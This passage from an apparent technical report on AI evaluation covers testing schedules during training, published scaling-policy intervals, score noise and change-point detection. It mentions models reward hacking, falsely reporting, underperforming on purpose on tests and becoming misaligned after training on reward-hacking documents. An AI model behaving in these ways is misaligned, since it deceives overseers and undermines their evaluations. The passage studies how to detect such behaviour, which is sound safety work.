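In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modeled that second kind of miss mathematically. They assumed that danger can be measured on a single scale, that tests can be ordered by the level of danger they detect, and that an AI model always fails tests above its true level. They estimated a model's danger as the highest level that any test detects, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. Results also persist, so if the battery stays the same, only the tests for newly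 reached levels provide information.

The battery has a sensitivity r at each level of danger, which is the rate at which its tests detect a model that has reached that level. If r is constant, the chance of having missed the crossing of a threshold y* by the time the true level is y is

e^(−r(y − y*)).

In the simulations, danger rose by one unit per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. The simulations compared a strong battery with one a quarter as sensitive, and the published results correspond to sensitivities of 2 and 0.5.

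| Tests available | Battery | Expected lag (time steps) | Chance of missing the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally sensitive at all levels | Strong | 0.5 | Close to 0 |
| Equally sensitive at all levels | Weak | 1.5 | Just under 10% |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | Strong | Just under 0.5 | About 10% |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | Weak | 1.27 | About 40% |

Removing the weak battery's harder tests shortens its lag without improving detection. The lag counts only the crossings that the battery eventually detects, and it now misses many that it used to detect late. A developer who reports an average detection delay should report the miss rate with it.

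Bova and colleagues identify two failure modes in such simulations. In one, the estimate of danger falls further below the true level as models outgrow the available tests. In the other, a threshold crossing goes undetected for a long time because evaluators concentrated their tests below the threshold. When the simulation placed the threshold beyond the point where sensitivity dropped, even the strong battery missed the crossing more than 80% of the time. Moving the testing effort to levels above 6 instead left a gap just past the threshold, which added about one time step to the lag. The estimate was also far too low before the threshold.

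Bova and colleagues trace these failures partly to uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and partly to competition. In one simulation, generous early funding keeps the estimate accurate for a while. Commercial pressure then reduces spending on new tests, and sensitivity collapses around the threshold. By then, the early accuracy has given everyone reason to trust the tests. They recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

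The numbers are illustrative, and the paper explains that r is hard to infer from real evaluations. The model also leaves out false alarms. It is useful here mainly because it shows that testing more often can't make up for tasks that fail to detect a change. Real batteries miss changes both because they are run too rarely and because their tasks are inadequate, so a developer who already tests often will eventually gain more from writing new tasks than from running the old ones again.

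### Uneven schedules

Tests do not have to be evenly spaced. Pythia, a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, has 154 checkpoints per model. EleutherAI saved one before training, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Eleven of the checkpoints come from the first 0.4% of the run. This spacing suits researchers who study how abilities form, because a model changes very quickly at the start.

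Hillebrandt wanted the opposite for safety testing, with intervals that shorten exponentially as a run approaches the performance of the last frontier model. For example, a developer could test at 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 94% of the previous model's effective compute. The rule needs a minimum interval, or it would require infinitely many tests before 100%. Past 100%, the run has no precedent, so the developer would keep testing at the minimum interval. This schedule makes sense if the main concern is a capability that no earlier model had. It would do little to detect a propensity such as false reporting, which can appear at any stage of reinforcement learning, even in a model well behind the frontier.

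An *adaptive* schedule depends on what happens during the run. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used one to choose checkpoints from their reinforcement-learning runs. They started with the earliest checkpoint that had a recorded reward, then repeatedly selected the next one whose reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at least 0.05 higher than the last. They also always included the checkpoint with the highest reward. In one setting, where the model had to build chains of words and criticise its own answer, a run of about 100 steps produced some 50 saved checkpoints, and the rule picked 10 or 11 of them.

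The rule limits the number of tests in advance, because a reward between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.05 at most 20 times. It also puts the tests where the model is learning fastest, which is a good place to look for reward hacking. Biddulph and Carroll applied the rule after training, so it has not been tried as a live schedule. They note that it can miss reward levels that occur between two saves, and they saved the model every 2 steps, instead of every 5 or 10, in settings where the reward rose more suddenly.

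A more serious weakness of a live version is that it would miss changes in behavior that barely affect the reward. Suppose a model earns 0.80 by solving tasks honestly and later earns 0.82 by cheating on most of them. The rule would not trigger a test. A developer could add a maximum interval between tests, such as 200 steps, that applies regardless of the reward.

Developers can also use quick tests to decide when to run more demanding ones. The Frontier Model Forum calls the quick ones "leading indicators", which include benchmark scores and perplexity on scientific text. A large jump in these indicators may warrant a more thorough assessment immediately, but if the model is improving predictably, developers can wait until the next scheduled one. An unexpectedly low score may also warrant investigation, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose. Some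 developers have started to build dashboards that show such indicators in real time, though this is not yet established practice.

The schedule also depends on the type of risk. According to the same report, misuse by people with few resources generally requires wide access to the model, so developers can test for it closer to release. They need earlier tests for autonomous action and deception, which can cause trouble inside the company, and for capabilities that would be especially dangerous if a sophisticated attacker stole the model during training.

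### Going back to saved checkpoints

Developers save checkpoints far more often than they test them, for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of pretraining on 504 chips, uses a standard formula for the best interval between saves,

T = √(2δM),

where δ is the time one save takes and M the mean time between failures. More frequent saves waste time on saving, and less frequent ones lose more work in a crash. The cluster in that analysis failed about every 56 hours. If a save took one minute, the best interval would be about 1.4 hours. The team behind Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters, used an equivalent formula and saved every 48 minutes, as it reports in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). That makes 30 checkpoints a day.

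When two successive tests give clearly different scores, a developer can go back and test the checkpoints saved between them. With tests every 5,000 steps and checkpoints every 250, there are 19 untested checkpoints in between. The developer tests the middle one, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. Five extra tests are enough to narrow the change down to a 250-step interval, without making the regular tests more frequent.

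This method assumes one lasting change and reliable tests. If each of the five tests has a 5% chance of pointing to the wrong half, the developer locates the change correctly only 77% of the time. Searching backwards also doesn't detect a change any sooner, and it can't find one that began and ended between two tests with similar scores, because the developer would have no reason to search. To search at all, the developer has to keep every checkpoint saved since the last test until the next results are in.

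*Loss Knows Best* (2026), which addresses a different problem, suggests how much information a sparse schedule loses. Its method looks for labelling errors in videos by tracking a network's loss on each frame across saved checkpoints. On a dataset of surgical videos, the detector scored 92.0 with every checkpoint, 89.1 with every second one and 85.7 with every tenth, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Labels with the wrong meaning often left a signal that lasted through much of training, so they remained fairly easy to find. Detecting errors in the order of events could depend more on the particular checkpoint, so dense sampling mattered more. The networks and task are very different from those in this field, but the results fit the delay calculation, which predicts that sparse testing loses little information about lasting changes and more about brief ones.

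### Intervals in written policies

AI developers began to publish testing intervals in 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to look for warning signs during training and to pause before a model's capabilities outgrew its security measures. It required testing after every fourfold rise in effective compute or every three months, whichever came sooner, and added a sixfold buffer.

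OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

| Policy | Rise in effective compute | Time limit | Intervals from 10^24 to 10^26 |
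|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2× | None stated | 6.6 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | 3 months | 3.3 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 2.6 |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | 4× | 6 months of fine-tuning and elicitation | 3.3 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | None | Risk report every 3–6 months | – |

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum time it allowed between evaluations. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in the list of changes that a three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive tests and better methods. This is one of the few published accounts of how a fixed interval worked in practice, and it supports the earlier concern about staff time.

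Under the 2025 version, a short preliminary assessment determined whether a model had crossed either limit since the last fully tested model. If it had, the full assessment and the resulting decision would ideally follow within about a month. If a model came out just below a threshold, the executive responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

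Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July has no compute interval. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date at most 30 days before publication. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has analysed publicly.

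These are deadlines for publication. The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, so the policy sets no limit on how long detection can take before then. Checkpoints not yet deployed internally do not trigger the rule. Anthropic may well test them often, but outsiders can no longer work out a minimum testing frequency from the policy.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lets developers decide how often to test. Signatories run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" that they define themselves, for example by time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access. They can therefore use any of the units discussed above, which is sensible because the phases of training behave so differently. But two companies can both comply while testing at very different rates.

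### How much a fourfold step can hide

With a fourfold interval, a model can reach three times the effective compute of the last tested model without a new test. Whether that is too much depends on how the capability grows. Under the power law in the previous section, where a tenfold rise in compute lifted a benchmark score from 40% to 50%, a further fourfold rise would lift it only to about 56%, a change few people would object to missing. Capabilities that jump are the main concern, because a model could acquire one right after a test and keep it for the rest of the interval.

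The time limit offers some protection. To explain how it measures progress, Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, so effective compute rises ninefold. At that pace a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, so a limit of three or six months would come first. If the pace doubled, effective compute would rise 81-fold a year, and a fourfold rise would take under four months. But these rates describe a company's progress from model to model, and a single training run can go through its last fourfold rise in weeks.

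Defenders of wide intervals can reply that the safety margin exists to cover growth between tests. If the alarm level is low enough, a model can grow fourfold in that time and still not be dangerous. Setting the alarm level this way requires the developer to know roughly how much compute separates the warning signs from the danger. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that nobody can currently justify any such estimate, because there is no method for predicting the size of the gap or even whether one exists. A single underlying improvement could produce the warning sign and the dangerous capability at the same time.

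Anthropic reached a similar conclusion and dropped its sixfold buffer in the same 2024 revision, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently the exact buffer required. It asked instead for informal estimates of how further training would change the results. This was reasonable because the sixfold figure had little support, but it also removed the justification for the fourfold interval.

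A margin therefore works well for capabilities that have grown smoothly over several models, because past scores show how much a fourfold increase in compute adds. No margin is reliably wide enough for a capability that might appear suddenly, and only more frequent testing limits how long the model can have it before anyone notices. Testing at every doubling of compute instead of every fourfold increase adds only three or four tests between 10^24 and 10^26 operations. That is little extra work if the tests are automated, but a lot if each one takes experts two weeks.

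## How much a score moves when nothing has changed

A developer who tests the same checkpoint twice will usually get two different scores. Scores from neighbouring checkpoints tend to differ a little more, and scores from two models trained by the same recipe may differ a lot more. An alarm rule has to allow for this variation, and the right allowance depends on what the developer is comparing.

### Five sources of variation

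The questions in a test are a sample of all the questions its designers could have written, and a different sample would give a different score. Language models also choose each token partly at random, so a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

Training adds three more sources of variation. The first is *checkpoint noise*, which is movement between nearby checkpoints that reflects no lasting change. Each training step adjusts the parameters to fit a small batch of data, which can turn borderline answers right or wrong. The other two sources, data order and random initialisation (the parameters' starting values), affect the whole run. Both depend on a *seed*, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices, so developers can repeat a run with a new seed to see how much the result varies.

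| Source | How to estimate it | Is one run enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Spread of results across questions | Yes |
| Sampling of answers | Several answers to each question from one checkpoint | Yes |
| Checkpoint noise | Scatter of nearby checkpoints around their trend, minus answer sampling | Yes |
| Data order | Several runs with the data in different orders | No |
| Random initialisation | Several runs with different starting values | No |

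The variance of a single checkpoint's result has two parts. One is the variance between questions, because some are harder than others, and the other is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. Collecting more answers per question reduces only the second part.

Every checkpoint gets the same questions, so a score curve shows the noise from sampling answers but not the noise from choosing questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Even if both models always gave the same answers to the same questions, a fresh set of 100 questions would typically change a score by about 5. A perfectly smooth curve can therefore be a poor guide to performance on tasks outside the test.

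Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against removing the randomness by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Suppose the model's chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. The variance of a single result is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the questions and 1/6 from answer sampling. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so its result on each question never changes. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from the questions, so repeated answers can't reduce it.

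### Comparing two checkpoints

Suppose a checkpoint gets 60% of 500 questions right. The standard error of its score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 2.2 percentage points.

If a second checkpoint has a similar score on 500 different questions, the errors combine, and the difference has a standard error of √(2.2² + 2.2²) = 3.1 points. If both answer the same questions, the developer can compare them question by question. This *paired* comparison has a smaller error, because a hard question lowers both scores. For two scores with standard errors SE₁ and SE₂ and a correlation ρ between their results on individual questions, the error of the difference is

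√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂).

With ρ = 0.7, that is 1.7 points.

The smallest change a test can reliably detect is larger than its standard error. *Statistical power* is the chance of detecting a change of a given size. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power with a 5% false alarm rate. To meet that standard, a change must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the false alarm rate plus 0.84 for the power).

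| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest change found with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 3.1 points | 8.7 points |
| Same questions, correlation 0.5 | 2.2 points | 6.1 points |
| Same questions, correlation 0.7 | 1.7 points | 4.8 points |

Even in the best of these cases, the test would miss a real fall of 4.8 points one time in five. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so finding a 2-point change at the same correlation would take about 2,800 questions. Tests that are too small can also rank checkpoints wrongly. In *What Broke & Why*, a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the test grew to 500.

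A correlation of 0.7 is optimistic if the model answers each question once. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score, which implies a correlation near 0.5. Randomness in the answers limits how high the correlation can be. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, testing one unchanged model twice would give a correlation of only 1/3.

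Averaging several answers per question helps most when the two models are very similar, as neighbouring checkpoints are. On two training curves for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the error from answer sampling was about six times the error from the choice of questions. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, and Wang could not separate them with an unpaired analysis. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, and it rose to 3.5 when Wang also averaged each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints. A developer who has run out of good questions can therefore make comparisons much more precise by asking the existing questions again.

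The usual formula can understate the standard error when questions are related. Reading-comprehension tests, for example, ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. One such test, DROP, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. When Miller took this grouping into account for Anthropic models, the standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 points from the usual formula.

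### Testing the same model twice

A developer can check the formulas' assumptions with a *null test*, which compares two sets of answers from one unchanged model. Jerry Kaplan (2026), a Stanford lecturer and not the Anthropic officer mentioned earlier, did this for a battery of propensity tests in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. One test measured self-interest, meaning whether a model accepts more resources or influence than its task needs. It had 30 questions in six wordings each. Kaplan treated each question, with all its wordings, as one independent unit, for the same reason that Miller grouped questions by passage.

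Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, so a 3-point change on this test is routine even when the model has not changed. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance, which suggests the calculated error bars were about right.

The smallest detectable change depended on the model. For a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, it was around 3 points, because rates close to 0% or 100% vary less. For another that gave the desired answer about 63% of the time, it was roughly 8 to 11 points on the same questions. On a test of 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so a drop from refusing 90% of those requests to refusing 80% could go undetected.

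An *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's answers, adds some error. When the judge in Jerry Kaplan's tests scored 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in comparisons, so adding questions would have improved precision much more than improving the judge.

This only measures how consistent a judge is. A consistent judge can still be too strict or too lenient, and more questions won't correct that. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the data grew, because they ignored the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. The extra data narrowed the interval around an inaccurate value. A developer who keeps the same judge and prompt throughout a run can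 expect much of this error to cancel when comparing checkpoints. It does not cancel when the developer compares a score with an absolute limit, such as the 5% limit on harmful answers suggested above.

### Movement between checkpoints

In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) tested checkpoints of seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. Scores rose over the long run but kept fluctuating in eight of nine task categories. The answers to many questions switched between right and wrong long after early training. Larger models were not consistently steadier, so developers can't count on scale to stabilize scores.

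Over the last fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's checkpoints, the standard deviation was 2.9 points for multiple-choice questions but only 0.6 for the average of all tasks. Movements in different tasks partly cancel out when averaged. These figures include any real improvement over that stretch, so they probably overstate the noise somewhat.

A developer can isolate checkpoint noise by subtracting the variance due to answer sampling from the total variance. Suppose the scores of ten neighbouring checkpoints scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and answer sampling alone would produce 2.0. Variances add, so checkpoint noise is √(2.5² − 2.0²) = 1.5 points. The choice of questions does not add to the scatter, because every checkpoint answered the same ones.

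To estimate how much answer sampling moves a checkpoint's score, one can measure the variation in answers to each question and average it over the questions. This works better than running the whole test several times and seeing how much the total varies, because five totals give a very rough estimate. In a simulation with 100 questions and five answers to each, Wang found that the variance of the estimate from totals was about 500 times that of the estimate from individual questions.

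Developers can also reduce checkpoint noise by averaging the parameters of several recent checkpoints, known as merging, and testing the result. If each checkpoint's noise is independent, merging N of them divides the variance by N. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combined merging with generating 16 answers per problem and counting a problem as solved if any answer was right. It measured how steadily scores rose during training, on a scale where 1 means that every checkpoint beats all earlier ones. For the largest model, the average over four mathematics and programming tests was 0.65 with neither technique, 0.73 with merging, 0.72 with multiple answers, and 0.81 with both. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, scores rose slightly less steadily with merging.

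Averaging makes sudden changes harder to spot in safety testing. If a fault rate jumps by 12 points, a five-checkpoint average of the scores rises by only 2.4 points at the first test and takes four more tests to show the full change. Merging the checkpoints' parameters instead produces a model that never existed during training and may not behave like any of those checkpoints. Developers therefore need to keep the individual scores alongside the average.

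### Measuring signal against noise

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough study of checkpoint noise, covers 30 benchmarks and 465 models, counting checkpoints as separate models. It aimed to identify which benchmarks help developers make decisions from small experiments. The benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics and code. The models ranged from 60 million to 32 billion parameters and included 225 trained on 25 different datasets, the last 30 checkpoints of four OLMo 2 models, and 73 open models from other families.

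They defined three quantities for each benchmark:

- noise = standard deviation of the last n checkpoints' scores in a run / their mean
- signal = largest difference between any two models trained with similar compute / the models' mean score
- signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

In one comparison, CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and MMLU had nearly equal signals, 0.056 and 0.054. But the noise was 0.010 for CommonsenseQA and 0.004 for MMLU, which gives signal-to-noise ratios of about 6 and 14. A difference between two models was therefore much more likely to be real on MMLU than on CommonsenseQA.

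On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, scores spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a model with a billion parameters. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. A developer who reported the best of those 30 scores would overstate the model's ability by most of a point.

Estimating this noise takes a fair number of checkpoints. For normally distributed scores, an estimate from five checkpoints falls within 20% of the true value only about 42% of the time, and an estimate from 20 does so about 78% of the time. Heineman and colleagues report better results for 20, but those 20 came from the same 30 checkpoints they used as the standard, which makes agreement more likely.

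They also tested whether checkpoint noise could substitute for variation between runs, which takes far more compute to measure. They trained ten models that differed only in random initialisation and ten that differed only in data order. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise at the end of a run correlated strongly with the variation due to initialisation (R² = 0.82) and to data order (R² = 0.86). It also correlated strongly with noise over the whole run (R² = 0.95). An R² of 1 would mean a perfect correlation.

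This is a useful shortcut for deciding which tests to distrust. The different kinds of noise can still differ in size, since two quantities can correlate perfectly when one is three times the other. The evidence comes from pretraining at one model size, so a developer can't assume the same relationship holds in reinforcement learning.

Benchmarks with higher ratios did lead to better decisions. The team ranked the 25 data collections using small models and checked how often each pair had the same order at a billion parameters. The ratio explained about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in this *decision accuracy*, while signal or noise alone explained little. Three changes improved the results:

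- **Dropping noisy parts of a test.** The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the whole test. For AutoBencher, a set of machine-written questions, the best six topics improved it by 5 points. Many of the noisiest MMLU subjects were also ones in which other researchers had found wrong answer keys.
- **Averaging scores over the final checkpoints.** Decision accuracy for the 30-task average rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. Averaging the small models' scores also reduced the error in forecasting a larger model on 20 of the 30 benchmarks.
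- **Changing the metric.** Instead of marking answers right or wrong, the team measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, in *bits per byte*, of text. The ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of benchmarks.

Having more questions did not guarantee steadier scores. AutoBencher had about 30,000 questions but more checkpoint noise than any other benchmark in the set, and even 300 questions from an easier science test gave steadier scores. More questions reduce the error that comes from which questions were chosen, but if training has temporarily changed the model's answers, a larger test only measures that change more precisely.

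The ratio suits the problem Heineman and colleagues were solving, and the Olmo 3 team later used it to choose tests for its own development. It is less suited to choosing safety tests. If every current model refuses 99% of a set of dangerous requests, the signal is close to zero, and a developer who followed the ratio would drop the test. Yet a fall to 90% during training would be obvious and important. For such tests, the smallest detectable change is a better guide than the spread between existing models. Bits per byte is also hard to apply to propensities, because they often have no single correct text to score.

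### When the training run is the unit

Testing a model on more tasks gives a better answer to whether that particular model has changed. Whether the training method causes the change is a different question. Each run gives only one result of using the method, however many tasks the developer tests it on, because a seed can raise or lower the scores on all of them together.

The variation between runs can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, reports that accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds. This was more than the effect of any change to the data or method tested in the study, and the paper withdrew five conclusions as a result. The variation made accuracy an unreliable measure of the method, but all three models still reasoned in Greek every time, which was the purpose of the training.

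Other runs are much more consistent. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on programming tasks with three seeds and found standard deviations of at most 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and roughly 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Three seeds give only a rough estimate, but the difference from the less consistent runs is too large to ignore. A developer therefore has to measure seed variation in its own setting instead of using a figure from another.

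Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, trained models with every combination of a set of starting values and a set of data orders, and found that the two contributed about equally to the variation. In this kind of fine-tuning, only a small final layer added to the pretrained model starts from random values. In pretraining, *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that data order might matter somewhat more than initialisation for which kinds of data contribute to learning. One of its runs had suffered a training failure and looked quite different from the others. A standard deviation describes the variation badly when there is a run like this, or when only some seeds acquire a behaviour.

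If runs vary with standard deviation σ, finding an average difference of δ between two methods with 80% power takes about

2 × (2.8 × σ / δ)²

runs of each method. With σ at 5 points, a 5-point difference takes 16 runs of each, and a 2-point difference takes 98. No developer will repeat a frontier training run 98 times.

Pooling answers from several training runs can hide the variation between runs. Suppose a developer trains five models by the same method, tests each on 500 questions, and gets an average of 60%. Treating the 2,500 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.0 point. But if the models' underlying scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each test has a sampling error of 2.2 points, the correct standard error is √((5² + 2.2²) / 5), or 2.4 points. The pooled confidence interval is therefore less than half as wide as it should be.

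In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reanalysed their own results for this reason. They were studying *emergent misalignment*, the broadly harmful behaviour that can appear after a model learns to reward hack. They trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable, hoping it would then learn to hack without becoming misaligned in other ways. Instead, it became more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents.

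The original error bars came from test samples pooled across all the runs in each group. In the reanalysis, Jose and Stastny reduced each reinforcement-learning run to one misalignment score. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36, so the groups did not overlap.

They then used an *exact permutation test*. If the documents had no effect, any four of the nine scores would have been equally likely to belong to the document group. Of the 126 ways to choose four scores from nine, only the actual grouping gives a difference this large. The p-value, the probability of a difference this large if the documents had no effect, is 1/126, or 0.008.

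That is also the smallest p-value this design could give, however many questions each model had answered. With five runs in each group, the minimum is 2/252, or about 0.008, because two of the 252 possible groupings are the most extreme, one in each direction. With three runs in each group, the minimum is 2/20, or 0.10, so a two-sided test of this kind cannot reach the usual 5% level.

The result holds under the stricter analysis. However, the four runs appear to start from the same document-trained model, so they measure how much reinforcement learning varies from that starting point, but not how much the outcome would change if the training on documents were repeated.

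The same reasoning applies to the control run in the invented example above, where the new data seemed to account for one point of a 21% rate of false reports. With one run on each side of the comparison and a run-to-run standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of that difference is at least 7 points. One control run is therefore not enough to rule out the new data as an important cause.

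## Finding a jump in a finished score curve

Once a training phase has ended, a developer can search its whole score curve for jumps. This is easier than detecting a jump while training continues, because the developer can use the scores on both sides of a suspected change. The result is a *change point*, an estimate of where in training the curve changes level or slope.

### Steps, bends and spikes

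Suppose the score at checkpoint t follows a straight line, a + bt, plus noise. The curve can depart from that line after some checkpoint τ in several ways:

| Change | Expected score after τ |
|---|---|
| Level (a step) | a + bt + s at every later checkpoint |
| Slope (a bend) | a + bt + c(t − τ) at every later checkpoint |
| Brief spike | a + bt + s at one or a few checkpoints, then a + bt again |

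After a step, the score continues along a new, parallel line. After a bend, it rises or falls at a new rate, but without a gap. The invented run in which false reports went from 7% to 19% and then down to 5% has a spike that lasted about four checkpoints.

A method designed to find steps will report a spike as two steps in opposite directions. For example, in *Changepoint Detection*, Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021) report that a search for steps in central England temperatures put one change on either side of the unusually cold year 1740. Scores can also become more erratic while their average stays the same. Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection*, also count this as a change point and estimate the noise separately before and after each candidate position.

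### Why the trend comes first

The simplest methods compare the average score before and after each checkpoint. Suppose a score rises by 2 points at each of 12 checkpoints. The last six scores then average 12 points more than the first six, even though the score never jumped. A method that fits only flat segments will represent this steady rise as a series of jumps.

The English temperature record shows how easily this happens. Shi and colleagues found seven change points when they fitted flat segments, but only three when each segment could have its own trend. They then generated 500 artificial series with the trend and scatter of the record since 1772. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard measure that weighs fit against complexity, favored the correct model, which has a trend, in only 18% of them and flat segments separated by jumps in the rest. Shi and colleagues therefore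 recommend including a trend whenever there is any reason to suspect one, as there is for almost every capability curve.

The trend must also have roughly the right shape. Capabilities tend to follow the logarithm of compute, so a curve plotted against training steps may bend early on. Plotting it against the logarithm of compute can remove the bend.

### The largest change in slope

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, used a very simple method to study how BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words, learned grammar. Their method takes a curve f and a spacing Δ, and finds the checkpoint t that maximises

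[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

This is the rise over the next Δ steps minus the rise over the previous Δ steps. If no checkpoint is exactly Δ steps away, they estimate the score there from the neighbouring checkpoints. The output is a single position, which they call a break.

In all three of their training runs, the loss dropped steeply over some 20,000 to 30,000 steps, and the formula located two breaks around that drop. At the first, parts of the network abruptly began to link words to their grammatical neighbours. At the second, accuracy rose on BLiMP, a test in which the model has to rate a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one. This order suggested that the grammatical ability depended on the links, so Chen and colleagues trained models with a penalty that suppressed the links. After 100,000 steps, these models scored 67% on BLiMP, compared with 74% for ordinary ones.

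The timing of a break can also matter for training decisions. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty partway through a run, the models turned out worst if it was removed in the middle of a sudden transition.

The method's weakness is that it uses only three points of the curve at a time. Take these 12 made-up scores, which appear to jump after the sixth:

31, 32, 34, 33, 35, 36, 47, 48, 50, 49, 51, 52

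With Δ = 1, the formula correctly picks the sixth score. With Δ = 2 it picks the fifth, and with Δ = 3 the fourth and sixth tie. The formula also amplifies noise: if each score has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the quantity the formula maximises has a standard deviation of √6 × σ, or about 2.4σ. It always returns a position, even for a curve that is only noise. As written, it detects upward bends, so a developer worried about a falling refusal rate has to reverse the sign.

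### A line with and without a step

Regression uses all the scores at once. The developer fits a straight line to the curve, then fits a line with a step at a chosen position, and compares the two fits. The second fit gives an estimate of the step's size, and the comparison indicates whether the step is worth adding.

For the 12 scores above, the best straight line rises 2.2 points per checkpoint and leaves a residual sum of squares (RSS, the total of the squared distances between scores and line) of 82.4. The line accounts for about 90% of the variation, so it would look like a good fit on a chart. Adding a step after the sixth score cuts the RSS to 3.9. The estimated step is 10.3 points, and the slope falls to 0.9 points per checkpoint. Comparing the averages of the two halves without accounting for the trend would put the step at 16 points.

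A model with more parameters always fits at least as well, so the developer needs to charge for them. With normally distributed noise, and leaving out a constant, the criterion is

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n,

where n is the number of scores and k the number of estimated parameters. Lower is better. The straight line has three parameters: its starting level, its slope and the noise variance.

| Model | RSS | k | BIC |
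|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 82.43 | 3 | 30.6 |
| Step after the sixth score, position known beforehand | 3.89 | 4 | −3.6 |
| Step after the sixth score, position found by searching | 3.89 | 5 | −1.1 |

The step model is clearly favoured even after the penalty for fitting the step's position. If both models were equally plausible initially, a BIC difference of 31.7 corresponds to odds of e^(31.7/2), or more than seven million to one. Those odds depend on unusually low noise: the scores scatter around the fitted lines by less than 0.7 points, whereas scores on a 400-question test would typically scatter by about 2.5 points at this level. With that much noise, the standard error of the step would be 2.9 points, so a step of 10.3 points would still stand out, but the evidence for it would be much weaker.

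A line that changes slope midway between the sixth and seventh scores fits no better than a straight line, so a bend cannot replace the step here.

### Paying for the search

If a developer knows in advance that the training data changed after the sixth checkpoint, they only need to test for a jump at that position. A developer who tries every position and keeps the best one is more likely to find an apparent jump that is due to chance.

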